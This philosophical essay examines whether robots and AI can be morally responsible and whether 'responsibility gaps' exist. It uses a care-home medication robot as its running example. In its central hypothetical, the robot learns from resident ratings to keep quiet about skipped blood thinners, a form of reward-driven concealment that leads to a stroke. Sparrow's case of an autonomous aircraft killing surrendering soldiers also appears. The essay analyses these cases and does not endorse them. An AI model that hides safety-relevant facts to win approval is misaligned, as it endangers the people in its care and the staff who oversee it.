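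Johnson's argument is weakest on freedom. She calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious" and admits that we cannot know whether an unpredictable computer is free in the morally relevant way, which makes it hard to conclude, as she does, that computers can never be moral agents. Many philosophers also think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, as long as they act on their own reasons. Johnson's best reply is a practical one, that people who treat the machine as the agent may stop investigating those who built and deployed it. That is a good reason to keep investigating them, but it doesn't show that a machine could never share the responsibility.

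The same gap appears in Arthur Kuflik's *Computers in control* (1999), which argues that people may defer to a computer with greater knowledge but cannot give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must periodically review whether it is working as they authorised it to, and be ready to withdraw its authority. But a supervisor's responsibility doesn't exclude responsibility in those supervised. Junior nurses, for example, still answer for their own mistakes when a senior nurse supervises them. To exclude the robot from responsibility, Kuflik needs the further claim that its program only expresses human intentions, which Alaieri and Vellino also attribute to him.

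### Moral judgment and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wrote about autonomous weapons in 2015, but one of their arguments would also apply to a nursing robot. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
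2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Premise 2 draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will eventually be a case where applying it mechanically seems wrong. For example, a care home could adopt the rule "always report a missed blood thinner" and then admit a dying resident who has agreed with her doctor to stop taking hers. The home could add an exception, but on McDowell's view there would always be another such case.

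Philosophical Disquisitions objects to premise 1 on the grounds that machines can infer principles from sample cases without anyone listing the principles. That was a modest hope in 2015, but the foundation models that now run some robots make moral judgments that nobody wrote down for them. A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network is still a code, just a very long one made of numbers. But McDowell argued only that people can't state good judgment as a set of rules, which leaves open whether a computation could produce it. The argument fails because it needs "codify" to mean "compute" in premise 1 and "state as principles" in premise 2.

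Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make another argument that this objection does not defeat. They say that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires something like a belief or a desire, and a machine has neither. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about letting him decide who dies. Just war theory, the traditional ethics of warfare, requires right intentions as well as right conduct.

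Purves and his co-authors accept that this argument against using such machines can be outweighed. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does not act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine, and it is hard to see how better motives make up for that.

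The argument is stronger for blame. A nurse who ignores the risk of a stroke has disregarded a reason she could have acted on, but if a robot can't act on moral reasons at all, its failure to respond to the same risk is only a malfunction.

Someone who thinks robots can be moral agents might reply that a reason is just a consideration that guides a choice. An engineer could test for this by changing the tablet in the robot's records from a vitamin to a blood thinner, and nothing else. If the robot now reports the missed dose, the danger to the resident was guiding it. The test is useful because it would expose a robot whose stated reasons have nothing to do with its choices. But a smoke alarm would pass a similar test, so acting for a reason must involve more than being guided by a consideration.

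*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) goes further and claims to prove that optimising systems cannot respond to norms. Its main target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model turns the rankings into a single score, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. Sarma argues that a system governed by norms must have some limits that nothing can outweigh, and must be able to stop when something threatens one of them, even if carrying on would score higher. In her view, training by score puts every value on one scale, so a large enough gain in one value can outweigh a loss in any other.

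This is a fair description of Winfield's consequence engine, in which enough danger can outweigh a betrayed confidence. The proof is less convincing for trained models, because an optimising process can produce something that doesn't itself optimise. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it produced people who treat some things as non-negotiable. Engineers can also put a hard stop outside the scoring, as Arkin did with his governor. Real autopilots can switch themselves off when their instruments conflict, as the one on Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 when its airspeed readings disagreed. The autopilot in Sarma's example instead keeps flying smoothly through a storm on contradictory readings, when a human pilot would suspend the process.

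Sarma's best reply is that an automatic cut-out follows a rule written for a foreseen fault, while a norm also covers situations that nobody expected. This difference is real, but it returns the debate to whether machines can learn to judge new cases well. The use of a single score in training doesn't settle that question.

### Suffering and punishment

Other philosophers focus on a robot's lack of feeling. Robert Sparrow, in his argument about autonomous weapons, and Peter Asaro both hold that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. For example, the home could switch the robot off for a week, but that wouldn't be a punishment because the robot wouldn't suffer.

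Blame doesn't always involve punishment, though. People blame the dead, and a family may want a nurse to admit that she was wrong without wanting her to suffer for it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz's version of the argument avoids this problem. She calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but have no sentience and therefore no moral understanding. The robot might rank "stroke" far above "embarrassment" on a list without understanding why either is bad.

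People born unable to feel physical pain know that it is wrong to hurt others, but they are not a counterexample to Véliz's argument that moral understanding requires some feeling, because they have felt fear and grief. The argument gives good reason to doubt that today's robots are blameworthy. It is weaker as a claim about all future robots, because nobody has a reliable test for feeling in a machine.

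### Accountability without responsibility

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders try to avoid the question of what a machine feels or intends. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it has three properties at the level of detail at which people choose to describe it:

- **Interactivity:** it changes state in response to a stimulus, as the robot does when it hears the resident's request.
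- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus, as the robot does when it starts the evening round by itself.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state, as the robot does when it learns to treat confidences differently.

Such an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold that people define, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is "no missed blood thinner goes unreported", a robot that fails to report even one missed dose is evil. But that does not make it responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their comparison with a dog, which can save a life or damage property, and which people can correct without considering it responsible. Similarly, people can hold a robot accountable by modifying or deleting it, without first finding a guilty human.

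A learning thermostat also has all three properties. It responds to the temperature, comes on by itself in the morning and adjusts its schedule to the household. So "accountable" in this sense means little more than "fit for correction", and Johnson could agree that the robot is fit for correction. This is much less than answerability, because a thermostat doesn't owe anyone an explanation. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a weak standard is useful, since someone should fix the robot tonight whatever an inquiry later decides about the staff. Their critics worry that correcting the robot leaves open who has to make amends to the family.

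Some pragmatists keep the word "responsibility" but treat it as what Alaieri and Vellino call a "social regulatory mechanism". On this view, people hold one another responsible to improve behaviour, so it makes sense to hold a robot responsible if that improves its behaviour too. But blame is also a response to what has already happened. The resident's daughter may want to know whether the robot deserves her anger, and telling her that anger would make it safer doesn't answer her question. A pragmatist could reply that a robot might one day take her complaint as a reason to change, much as a colleague would. That would make blaming it more sensible, but engineers can already correct a robot without blaming it.

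Daniel Dennett and John Sullins set a higher standard. Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like the fictional HAL 9000. Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot nurse, for example, would be a full moral agent if it could carry out its duties autonomously and understood its role in the health system. He thought such robots were some time away. His test relies on whether the robot appears to understand its duties. A language model can now describe a nurse's duty of confidentiality fluently, but it could argue just as fluently that nurses have no such duty. This suggests that appearing to understand is too weak a test.

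### The comparison with companies

People already hold some non-human agents responsible, including companies and states. The philosopher Christian List built an argument on this in 2021, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is fit to be responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can make moral judgments about its options, and controls which one it takes.
2. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, although it has no consciousness of its own.
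3. So an AI system could in principle meet them without being conscious.

In earlier work with Philip Pettit, List showed that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. This was his answer to the objection that a company is nothing more than its people. Suppose three managers have to decide whether the robot should report a resident. They agree that it should only if the missed dose is dangerous and she doesn't understand the danger.

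| | Is the dose dangerous? | Does she misunderstand the danger? | Should the robot report her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers oppose reporting her. But if they vote on each of the two factual questions and then apply the agreed rule, the robot will report her. The home's position is therefore not just the majority view of its managers, and a family could reasonably criticise the home for it even if no single manager deserves blame.

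We can learn less about robots from this example. Every answer in the table came from a manager who knows what it is to be ill or afraid. If a court fines the home, people there will worry about their jobs and change the procedure. A company combines the moral understanding of several people in an unusual way, but it still depends on that understanding. List could reply that his conditions concern what an agent can do, whatever it is made of. The dispute is then about whether moral judgment requires feeling, and we can't settle that by looking at companies, because they are made up of people who feel.

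### Does learning shift the burden?

Alaieri and Vellino argue that learning makes a robot more responsible, particularly because it can learn from its mistakes. Such a robot is usually also less predictable, which raises the question of whether unpredictability alone affects its responsibility.

If an engineer makes the robot toss an electronic coin before it decides whether to keep a secret, nobody can predict what it will do with any particular secret. But the robot is no more responsible than before, because it has gained no understanding or control. The engineer is still largely responsible, since she knows that about half of all dangerous secrets will go unreported, even if she doesn't know which ones.

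A guide dog is a harder case because it learns from its mistakes and can still surprise its trainer. Sullins thinks the dog deserves some of the praise for its work. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, agrees that a dog can be partly responsible but denies that a robot can. A dog has a nature that existed before anyone trained it, whereas people create everything about a robot, including the way it learns. But having a nature that nobody created isn't enough to make something responsible, since a river has one too and nobody blames it for flooding. Balogh also cites the claim that people completely understand a robot's circuits, but they could understand the circuits without knowing what a trained network will do with a secret.

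When a dog bites a visitor, people ask what the owner knew and why the dog wasn't on a lead. They may retrain the dog or have it put down, but they don't usually think it should have known better. A dog can therefore learn, surprise people and respond to correction without being blameworthy.

Alaieri and Vellino themselves compare a robot to a child. A three-year-old learns quickly and is very hard to predict, but few people would seriously blame her for giving away a secret. By 16 she is usually more predictable and much more responsible, so unpredictability can't be what makes the difference. She now meets the knowledge and control conditions because she has learned why secrets matter and what might happen if she keeps one, can resist the temptation to tell, and can explain herself afterwards.

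Perhaps a robot could acquire these abilities too. How it changes after the stroke would be some evidence. If it only starts reporting that one brand of tablet, it has adjusted a habit. If it also becomes more careful about missed insulin and can say what it had overlooked, it has learned something closer to a reason. But then its abilities would make it responsible, not the fact that it learned them. If an engineer could install the same abilities on the robot's first day, it would be just as responsible, so Alaieri and Vellino's claim fails as it stands.

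In Uniaktuell's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that autonomy is not enough for responsibility, because a responsible system would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions. She doesn't believe that current systems do this, and says that a language model only mimics what it has been taught. Young children also mimic a great deal, so this is a better objection to today's models than to everything that might develop from them.

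### Electronic persons

Lawmakers could make robots legal persons without settling whether they are moral agents, because a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties, such as a company. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution's other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

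More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and argued that no existing kind of personhood suited robots. Giving robots the status of natural persons would imply that they had human rights, and the corporate model didn't fit because a company has people who represent and direct it.

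Another worry is that making robots electronic persons would shield the people and companies responsible for the harm robots cause. A victim's family could not collect damages from a robot that owns nothing, and the manufacturer might escape paying. Balogh imagines someone who hijacks their spouse's self-driving car, kills the spouse for the life insurance, and avoids punishment because the law blames the car. Supporters can reply that an electronic person would need its own insurance or fund, but the owner can buy insurance without the robot becoming a person. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

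Holding a machine itself responsible makes more sense when it has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be nobody to sue. They point out that maritime law already deals with absent owners by letting a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious.

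Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and reassemble. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, with a bundle that recognises the river's importance to local Māori. An ownerless AI could have a very different bundle that let courts seize its money but didn't let it vote. It would also need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that people could find it.

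This is a good answer to the problem of ownerless systems, but the care-home robot has an owner who can be found. Selling the robot also might not raise enough money. If it is worth €30,000 and the resident's care after her stroke costs €300,000, the sale would cover only a tenth of the bill.

Leibo and colleagues also want to set aside debates about what an AI really is, because they think such debates make no practical difference. They are right about a ship, which is sold to pay the people it harmed. But if the home also wants the robot to behave better, it matters whether the robot understands what it did wrong or has only learned to avoid getting caught. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agrees that society can choose whether to treat machines as moral agents, but she sees no coherent reason to build machines that would compete with people for that status.

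Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, defends legal personhood even for machines that work for an organisation. Her main example of responsibility is an autonomous weapon, which would have a legal duty not to attack civilians because it works as a "quasi-employee" of the armed forces. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, so the organisation could have to pay for the machine's wrongs, since the machine has no money. In the care home, the robot would owe the resident a duty of care, and the home would pay if the robot breached it.

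That largely answers the worry about people using robots to avoid responsibility. But a legislature could get the same result more simply by making the home liable for the robot's mistakes. Another reason Rivers prefers personhood is that the law may lose some of its integrity when something without legal duties takes over a role that used to carry them. The resident once had a nurse who owed her a duty of care, and she shouldn't lose that protection because a machine now brings her tablets. But the home can owe her that duty instead of the robot.

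## When a robot learns for itself, is anyone responsible for the harm it does?

If the care-home robot is not to blame for keeping quiet about the blood thinner, perhaps one of the people around it is. Suppose its engineer set it to learn from how highly residents rate it and whether they take their tablets the next day. Residents give it low ratings and start hiding their tablets when it reports them for skipping doses, but they usually take the next dose if it keeps their secret. After a year it keeps quiet about skipped tablets of every kind, and a resident who has skipped her blood thinner has a stroke.

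The engineer can say that she never wrote such a rule. The manager bought a robot that had passed its tests, and nobody told the nurse that the robot kept secrets. If all three excuses are valid, nobody is responsible for the harm, which is called a responsibility gap.

### Control, foresight and machines that learn

The term comes from a programmer who became a philosopher. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

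1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. That includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
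4. Nobody else has more control than they do, so nobody is responsible.
5. Societies will not give up such machines, so these cases will become more common.

The user of an ordinary machine learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and this passes control from the maker to her. A similar understanding applies even to a candle. If a candle in normal use burns the house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

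Matthias uses the example of a vehicle on Mars to show how learning affects responsibility. In the first case, a technician steers the vehicle from Earth, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself, having learned from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and it drives into a hole without any command from the technician. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading pictures after it landed.

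A machine that learns by trial and error on the job is bound to make some mistakes. Matthias describes a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's overall performance will improve, but not that the lift will come when a particular passenger calls it.

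The argument is weakest on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. The engineer couldn't have predicted that the robot would keep this secret on this evening. But she rewarded it for high ratings, so she could have foreseen that it would learn to please residents. Matthias objects that a statistical forecast can't rule out error. That is true, but a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the risk without knowing which child will step out. Matthias also concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point, though for the resident's family it would be close to the main one.

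Matthias's claim that societies can't do without such machines is also less convincing in a care home. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, where nobody could check its answers. The care home, by contrast, has a nurse, and the engineer could have locked the rule on blood thinners while letting the robot learn about everything else. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which suggests he thinks some people have power over these machines.

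### Whom to try for a robot's war crime

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that there is a responsibility gap by ruling out each party who might be held responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his scenario, the aircraft knows they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, rather than because of a malfunction or mistake. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an autonomous aircraft does it.

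The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

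The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, at least for weapons that are merely unpredictable. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for these, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But he argues that the officer isn't responsible for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. He also rules out the only remaining candidate, the machine itself, because it can't suffer punishment.

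Sparrow also holds that in war someone must be able to take responsibility for each death, because anything less shows no respect for the enemy's life. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because either the victims would have nobody to hold responsible or an officer would take the blame for something the officer could not control.

Sparrow's concession about artillery limits the scope of his argument. The care-home robot is unpredictable, but it doesn't have ends of its own in the strong sense he means. By his reasoning, the manager who put it on the medicine round may be in the same position as the officer who orders the guns to fire.

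Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for anyone to control fully but too immature to be responsible. This comparison partly weakens his argument, because people do blame commanders who send children into battle. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children and using them to fight, though this did not make him guilty of everything they did. The manager may likewise be responsible for letting a poorly tested robot handle secrets, even if nobody is responsible for its choice that evening.

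In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command. A care home also has a chain of command, from the company's directors through the manager to the nurse on duty.

### Four gaps in place of one

Sparrow and Matthias mainly ask who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility, only one of which is about blame.

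| Gap | What is missing | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The engineer, the manager and the nurse all have good excuses |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own and each other's conduct | Neither the nurse nor the engineer can tell the resident's daughter why the robot kept the secret |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The council that funds the home can't find out how the supplier's software treats confidences |
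| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The engineer thinks secrets are the home's business, and the manager thinks they are the engineer's |

Learning is only one cause of responsibility gaps. A trained network is hard to explain, but a supplier may also refuse to disclose how its software works, to keep its methods from competitors. If a care home divided its medicine round among four firms, staff could lose track of who was supposed to do what, even if the robot followed fixed rules. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist" for presenting the gap as new and intractable when bureaucracies had long produced similar ones.

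Failing to take active responsibility for what a robot might do can make someone culpable, which closes the gap in culpability. Suppose the engineer never considered what the robot would do with secrets. If she had a duty to consider it, overlooking that duty doesn't excuse her. Because nobody took responsibility beforehand, the home may have several people to blame after the stroke.

The gaps also need different remedies. A better explanation of the network would help the nurse talk to the daughter, but it wouldn't make the engineer care about secrets. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole system for meaningful human control, which they think could address all four gaps.

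### The wish to punish

Insurance, or a rule of strict liability that makes a firm pay without proof of fault, could cover the cost of the resident's care. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that a different gap would remain:

1. When someone suffers a serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more of the harm.
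3. So people will want to punish the robots, or those who made them or put them to work.
4. But robots are not fit for punishment, and the people behind them often won't deserve it.
5. So people will look for someone to punish and find nobody suitable.

For Danaher, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough. Suppose an inquiry finds that the engineer should have run one more test. She is then somewhat to blame, so Matthias's gap no longer exists, but a victim's daughter who wants to see someone in prison still has nobody who deserves to be there.

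Part of this argument is a prediction about psychology, which could come true without showing that anything is morally missing. If nobody deserves punishment, the wish to punish is out of place, but people may still feel it and may settle on a scapegoat, such as the nurse who happened to be on duty. Danaher isn't objecting to robots or claiming that society urgently needs to fill the gap.

### Have people really lost control?

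Several philosophers reject the claim that nobody has enough control. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can still have control over whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people already have many ways of holding one another responsible. Königs (2022) makes a slightly weaker claim in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, but gives a simple case that supports their views.

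Königs imagines an engineer who builds, programs and operates a self-driving vehicle by herself. She can't predict its movements once it sets off, and she has made no effort to reduce the risks. It injures some bystanders. She can't excuse herself by saying that the vehicle was unpredictable, because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm didn't result from carelessness or malice. He then challenges defenders of the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one.

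That is hard to do in the care home. The engineer might have behaved in any of these ways:

| What the engineer did | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|
| Never tested what the robot does with secrets about high-risk drugs | Yes, for negligence |
| Tested it before delivery, then let it learn for a year without checking it | Probably, since she knew it could change |
| Locked the rule on high-risk drugs and checked it every month, but the robot mistook a new blood thinner for a vitamin | Probably not |

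Only the case of the mistaken drug could be a responsibility gap, and it seems much like the failure of a well-made brake. Careful testing can't rule out such failures. If a robot passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If people in the homes that use the robot tell it 2,000 secrets about high-risk drugs a year, about six could go unreported at that rate. The engineer and the homes have to decide whether this risk is acceptable, and they can be held responsible for that decision.

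Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which Königs discusses, might explain why the robot's mistake differs from a brake failure. Under this definition, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a human who did the same would have been. A nurse who knowingly kept quiet about a blood thinner would be responsible, whereas no human does what a brake does. Königs objects that the definition doesn't settle which human to imagine. A nurse who honestly mistook the new drug for a vitamin might be blameless too.

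### Why a gap might not matter

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may sometimes arise, but he doubts that they are much of a problem. He argues that such gaps don't remove people's incentive to take care, because careless people are still blameworthy.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it. This part of the dispute is about words. Königs had already noted that some philosophers call something a gap only if it would be appropriate to hold somebody responsible. If he used the word that way, he says, he would conclude that there are no gaps.

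Champagne's other objection is stronger. Königs expects engineers to foresee and limit the harm a machine might do, and Champagne thinks that nobody can do this with a truly autonomous one. Such a machine would be like the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys who might choose their own direction when fired. But Champagne also accepts that learning machines behave in recognisable patterns, and engineers can test for those. If a robot goes wrong once in 50 tests, people can decide not to use it. Königs therefore has the better argument for today's robots.

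Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept some responsibility gaps because people already tolerate them with bridges, which may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such a gap if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this takes the hardest part for granted, that someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. They are right that this is hard, since care homes, for example, have no agreed number of simulated secrets that a robot must handle correctly before it starts work.

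In 2022, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and a person who makes one may feel guilty for years however well she chose. If a robot chose instead, nobody would have to carry that burden. This is more plausible for a hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients than for the resident's secret, because a nurse could have talked to the resident and perhaps avoided the dilemma. Somebody also has to decide to let the robot choose, and she would be careless not to ask first what it was likely to do.

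### The lorry driver who did nothing wrong

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, asks who owes the victims an answer and finds too many people where Matthias found none. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if

- she caused it or contributed to it, and
- she already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

She need not have done anything wrong, which is why Kiener calls this strict answerability. He bases his argument on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck:

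1. Every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people.
2. A reason for doing something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who doesn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener takes this idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner.
3. So the driver should now do the next best thing.
4. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the child's parents disrespect and hurt them further.
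5. He can avoid this by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care.
6. So he owes them an answer, although he is not to blame.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver should do after the accident, but says the argument is not conclusive.

Now suppose software is driving the lorry. It mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well, and the lorry skids into a pedestrian. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. The people who tested the lorry, designed its warnings or checked it against the regulations are also answerable if their work contributed.

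Kiener argues that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. How much a person contributed may affect how strong her obligation to answer is, and whom the family should ask first, but not whether she is answerable. He excludes anyone whose faulty backup system was never activated, even if it would have caused the same crash.

The argument works well for the people most closely involved in the crash. An engineer who told the family that the crash had nothing to do with her would seem as callous as a driver who said so. The condition about duty also rules out people who contributed only by chance, such as a customer whose order put the lorry on that road. But the argument is less persuasive for someone who ran a few simulations two years earlier. Few people would think her callous for leaving the reply to her employer. Kiener can say that she owes an answer only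 if the family asks, and that a short one will do. His conclusion is then easier to accept, but some of the responsibility he finds is very slight.

Williams's driver can probably say what happened, for instance that the child ran out from behind a parked van, but the engineer may not know why the network classified fog as clear air. Kiener doesn't think answering requires a detailed explanation, and would sometimes accept "I did my best, but I failed". A family could hear this from six people and still not know why the lorry sped up. There can be an abundance of people who owe an answer and still be a gap in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability.

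The care home case raises another difficulty, because the robot did harm by saying nothing. Kiener leaves omissions aside. If failing to prevent a stroke doesn't count as causing it, his two conditions don't show that anyone is answerable for the robot's silence. If it does count, the nurse who didn't look in the cup may be answerable, and so may the doctor who never asked about missed doses. The natural solution is to count an omission as a cause only if the person had a duty to act. But then whether the person is answerable depends largely on that duty, and causation adds little.

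Kiener recognises that an abundance of responsible people is also a problem. The family can't question all of them, and picking one arbitrarily would be unjust. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener suggests a solution, arguing that people can make themselves answerable just by saying so, before or after the harm, much as they can give consent. Kiener rejects a proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their weapons do. In the care home, the manager and the supplier's chief engineer could both promise families that they would answer for the robot, since the manager alone might know too little about the software.

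Defenders of the gap can object that this still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody thinks anyone should be. He challenges defenders to explain why people would still need someone to blame if they had a fair way of getting answers. If those answers showed that someone was at fault, people could still blame that person.

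### Engineers as parents

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) also accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers still have duties. Goetze compares them to the parents of an angry child who pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but people expect them to apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

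Goetze explains this by saying that the parents are morally entangled with their child, because it is unclear where their influence ends and the child's conduct begins. The care-home robot's engineer is similarly entangled with the robot, because she chose its training data and rewards and decided when it had learned enough. Goetze would therefore expect her to apologise to the family, explain what she can and change the robot.

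Goetze thinks legal liability and professional codes do not adequately answer the moral question, because they assign responsibility to someone without showing why it should be hers. Entanglement does offer a reason, but Goetze also holds that an entanglement is stronger if the connection matters more to a person's identity. This has the odd consequence that an engineer who loves her work would owe the family more than one who does it only for the money. Kiener's account avoids this, since both engineers had the same duty to guard against the harm.

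### Many hands and control gaps

Kiener's problem of choosing among many responsible people resembles what philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, and investigators had to work out each person's part. In a true responsibility gap, investigators would find nobody responsible even if they knew every fact.

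Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a whole. That fits most real robots, including the care home's, which has a supplier, an owner and several users. But Königs's engineer built and operated her vehicle alone. If she had taken every precaution and it had still injured someone, no one else would have contributed to the harm and there would be no group to hold responsible, so it is hard to see how either problem could explain the gap.

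Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would say that no responsibility was missing. She is to blame if she didn't take enough care, and otherwise the harm was blameless. They think the real danger is a control gap, where a machine's control over its own behaviour is too poor to keep the risk acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also separates problems of control from problems of knowledge, and proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with a separate concept for each.

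The concept of a control gap is useful because a care home can look for one before anyone gets hurt. A robot that fails to report one in ten missed doses of blood thinner has a control gap from its first day, even if nobody has a stroke for years. But finding the gap after a stroke doesn't settle who should go to see the resident's daughter.

### Which disagreements are about words

*Responsibility gaps and technology* concludes that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology. This is true of much of the debate. Suppose the engineer locked and checked the rule on high-risk drugs, but the robot mistook the new blood thinner for a vitamin. Matthias would probably say that nobody is responsible, while Kiener would say that several people are. They could still agree that nobody deserves blame and that the engineer's work contributed to the stroke.

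Matthias and Kiener do disagree about whether the engineer owes the family an answer. Matthias thinks responsibility requires control, whether it means owing an explanation or being open to blame. Kiener thinks a person can owe an answer for something she couldn't control. The lorry driver's case is a good reason to side with Kiener, at least for people as closely involved as the engineer.

Danaher's retribution gap is compatible with either view, because people may want to punish someone even if nobody deserves it. Calling the same failure a control gap or a responsibility gap is often a choice about whether to focus on the machine's risks or on the people behind it. A more serious disagreement, which agreeing on definitions wouldn't settle, is whether victims lose something important when nobody is to blame. Sparrow thinks they do, at least in war, and Königs doubts it.

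It also would not settle how much care an engineer must take before she has a good excuse. Suppose one resident a week tells the robot about a missed dose of blood thinner, and the robot has just learned to keep quiet about it. About 50 missed doses could go unreported before the engineer finds out if she checks what the robot has learned once a year, compared with about four if she checks once a month. Most people would blame her for waiting a year, but they might reasonably disagree about whether to blame her for waiting a month.

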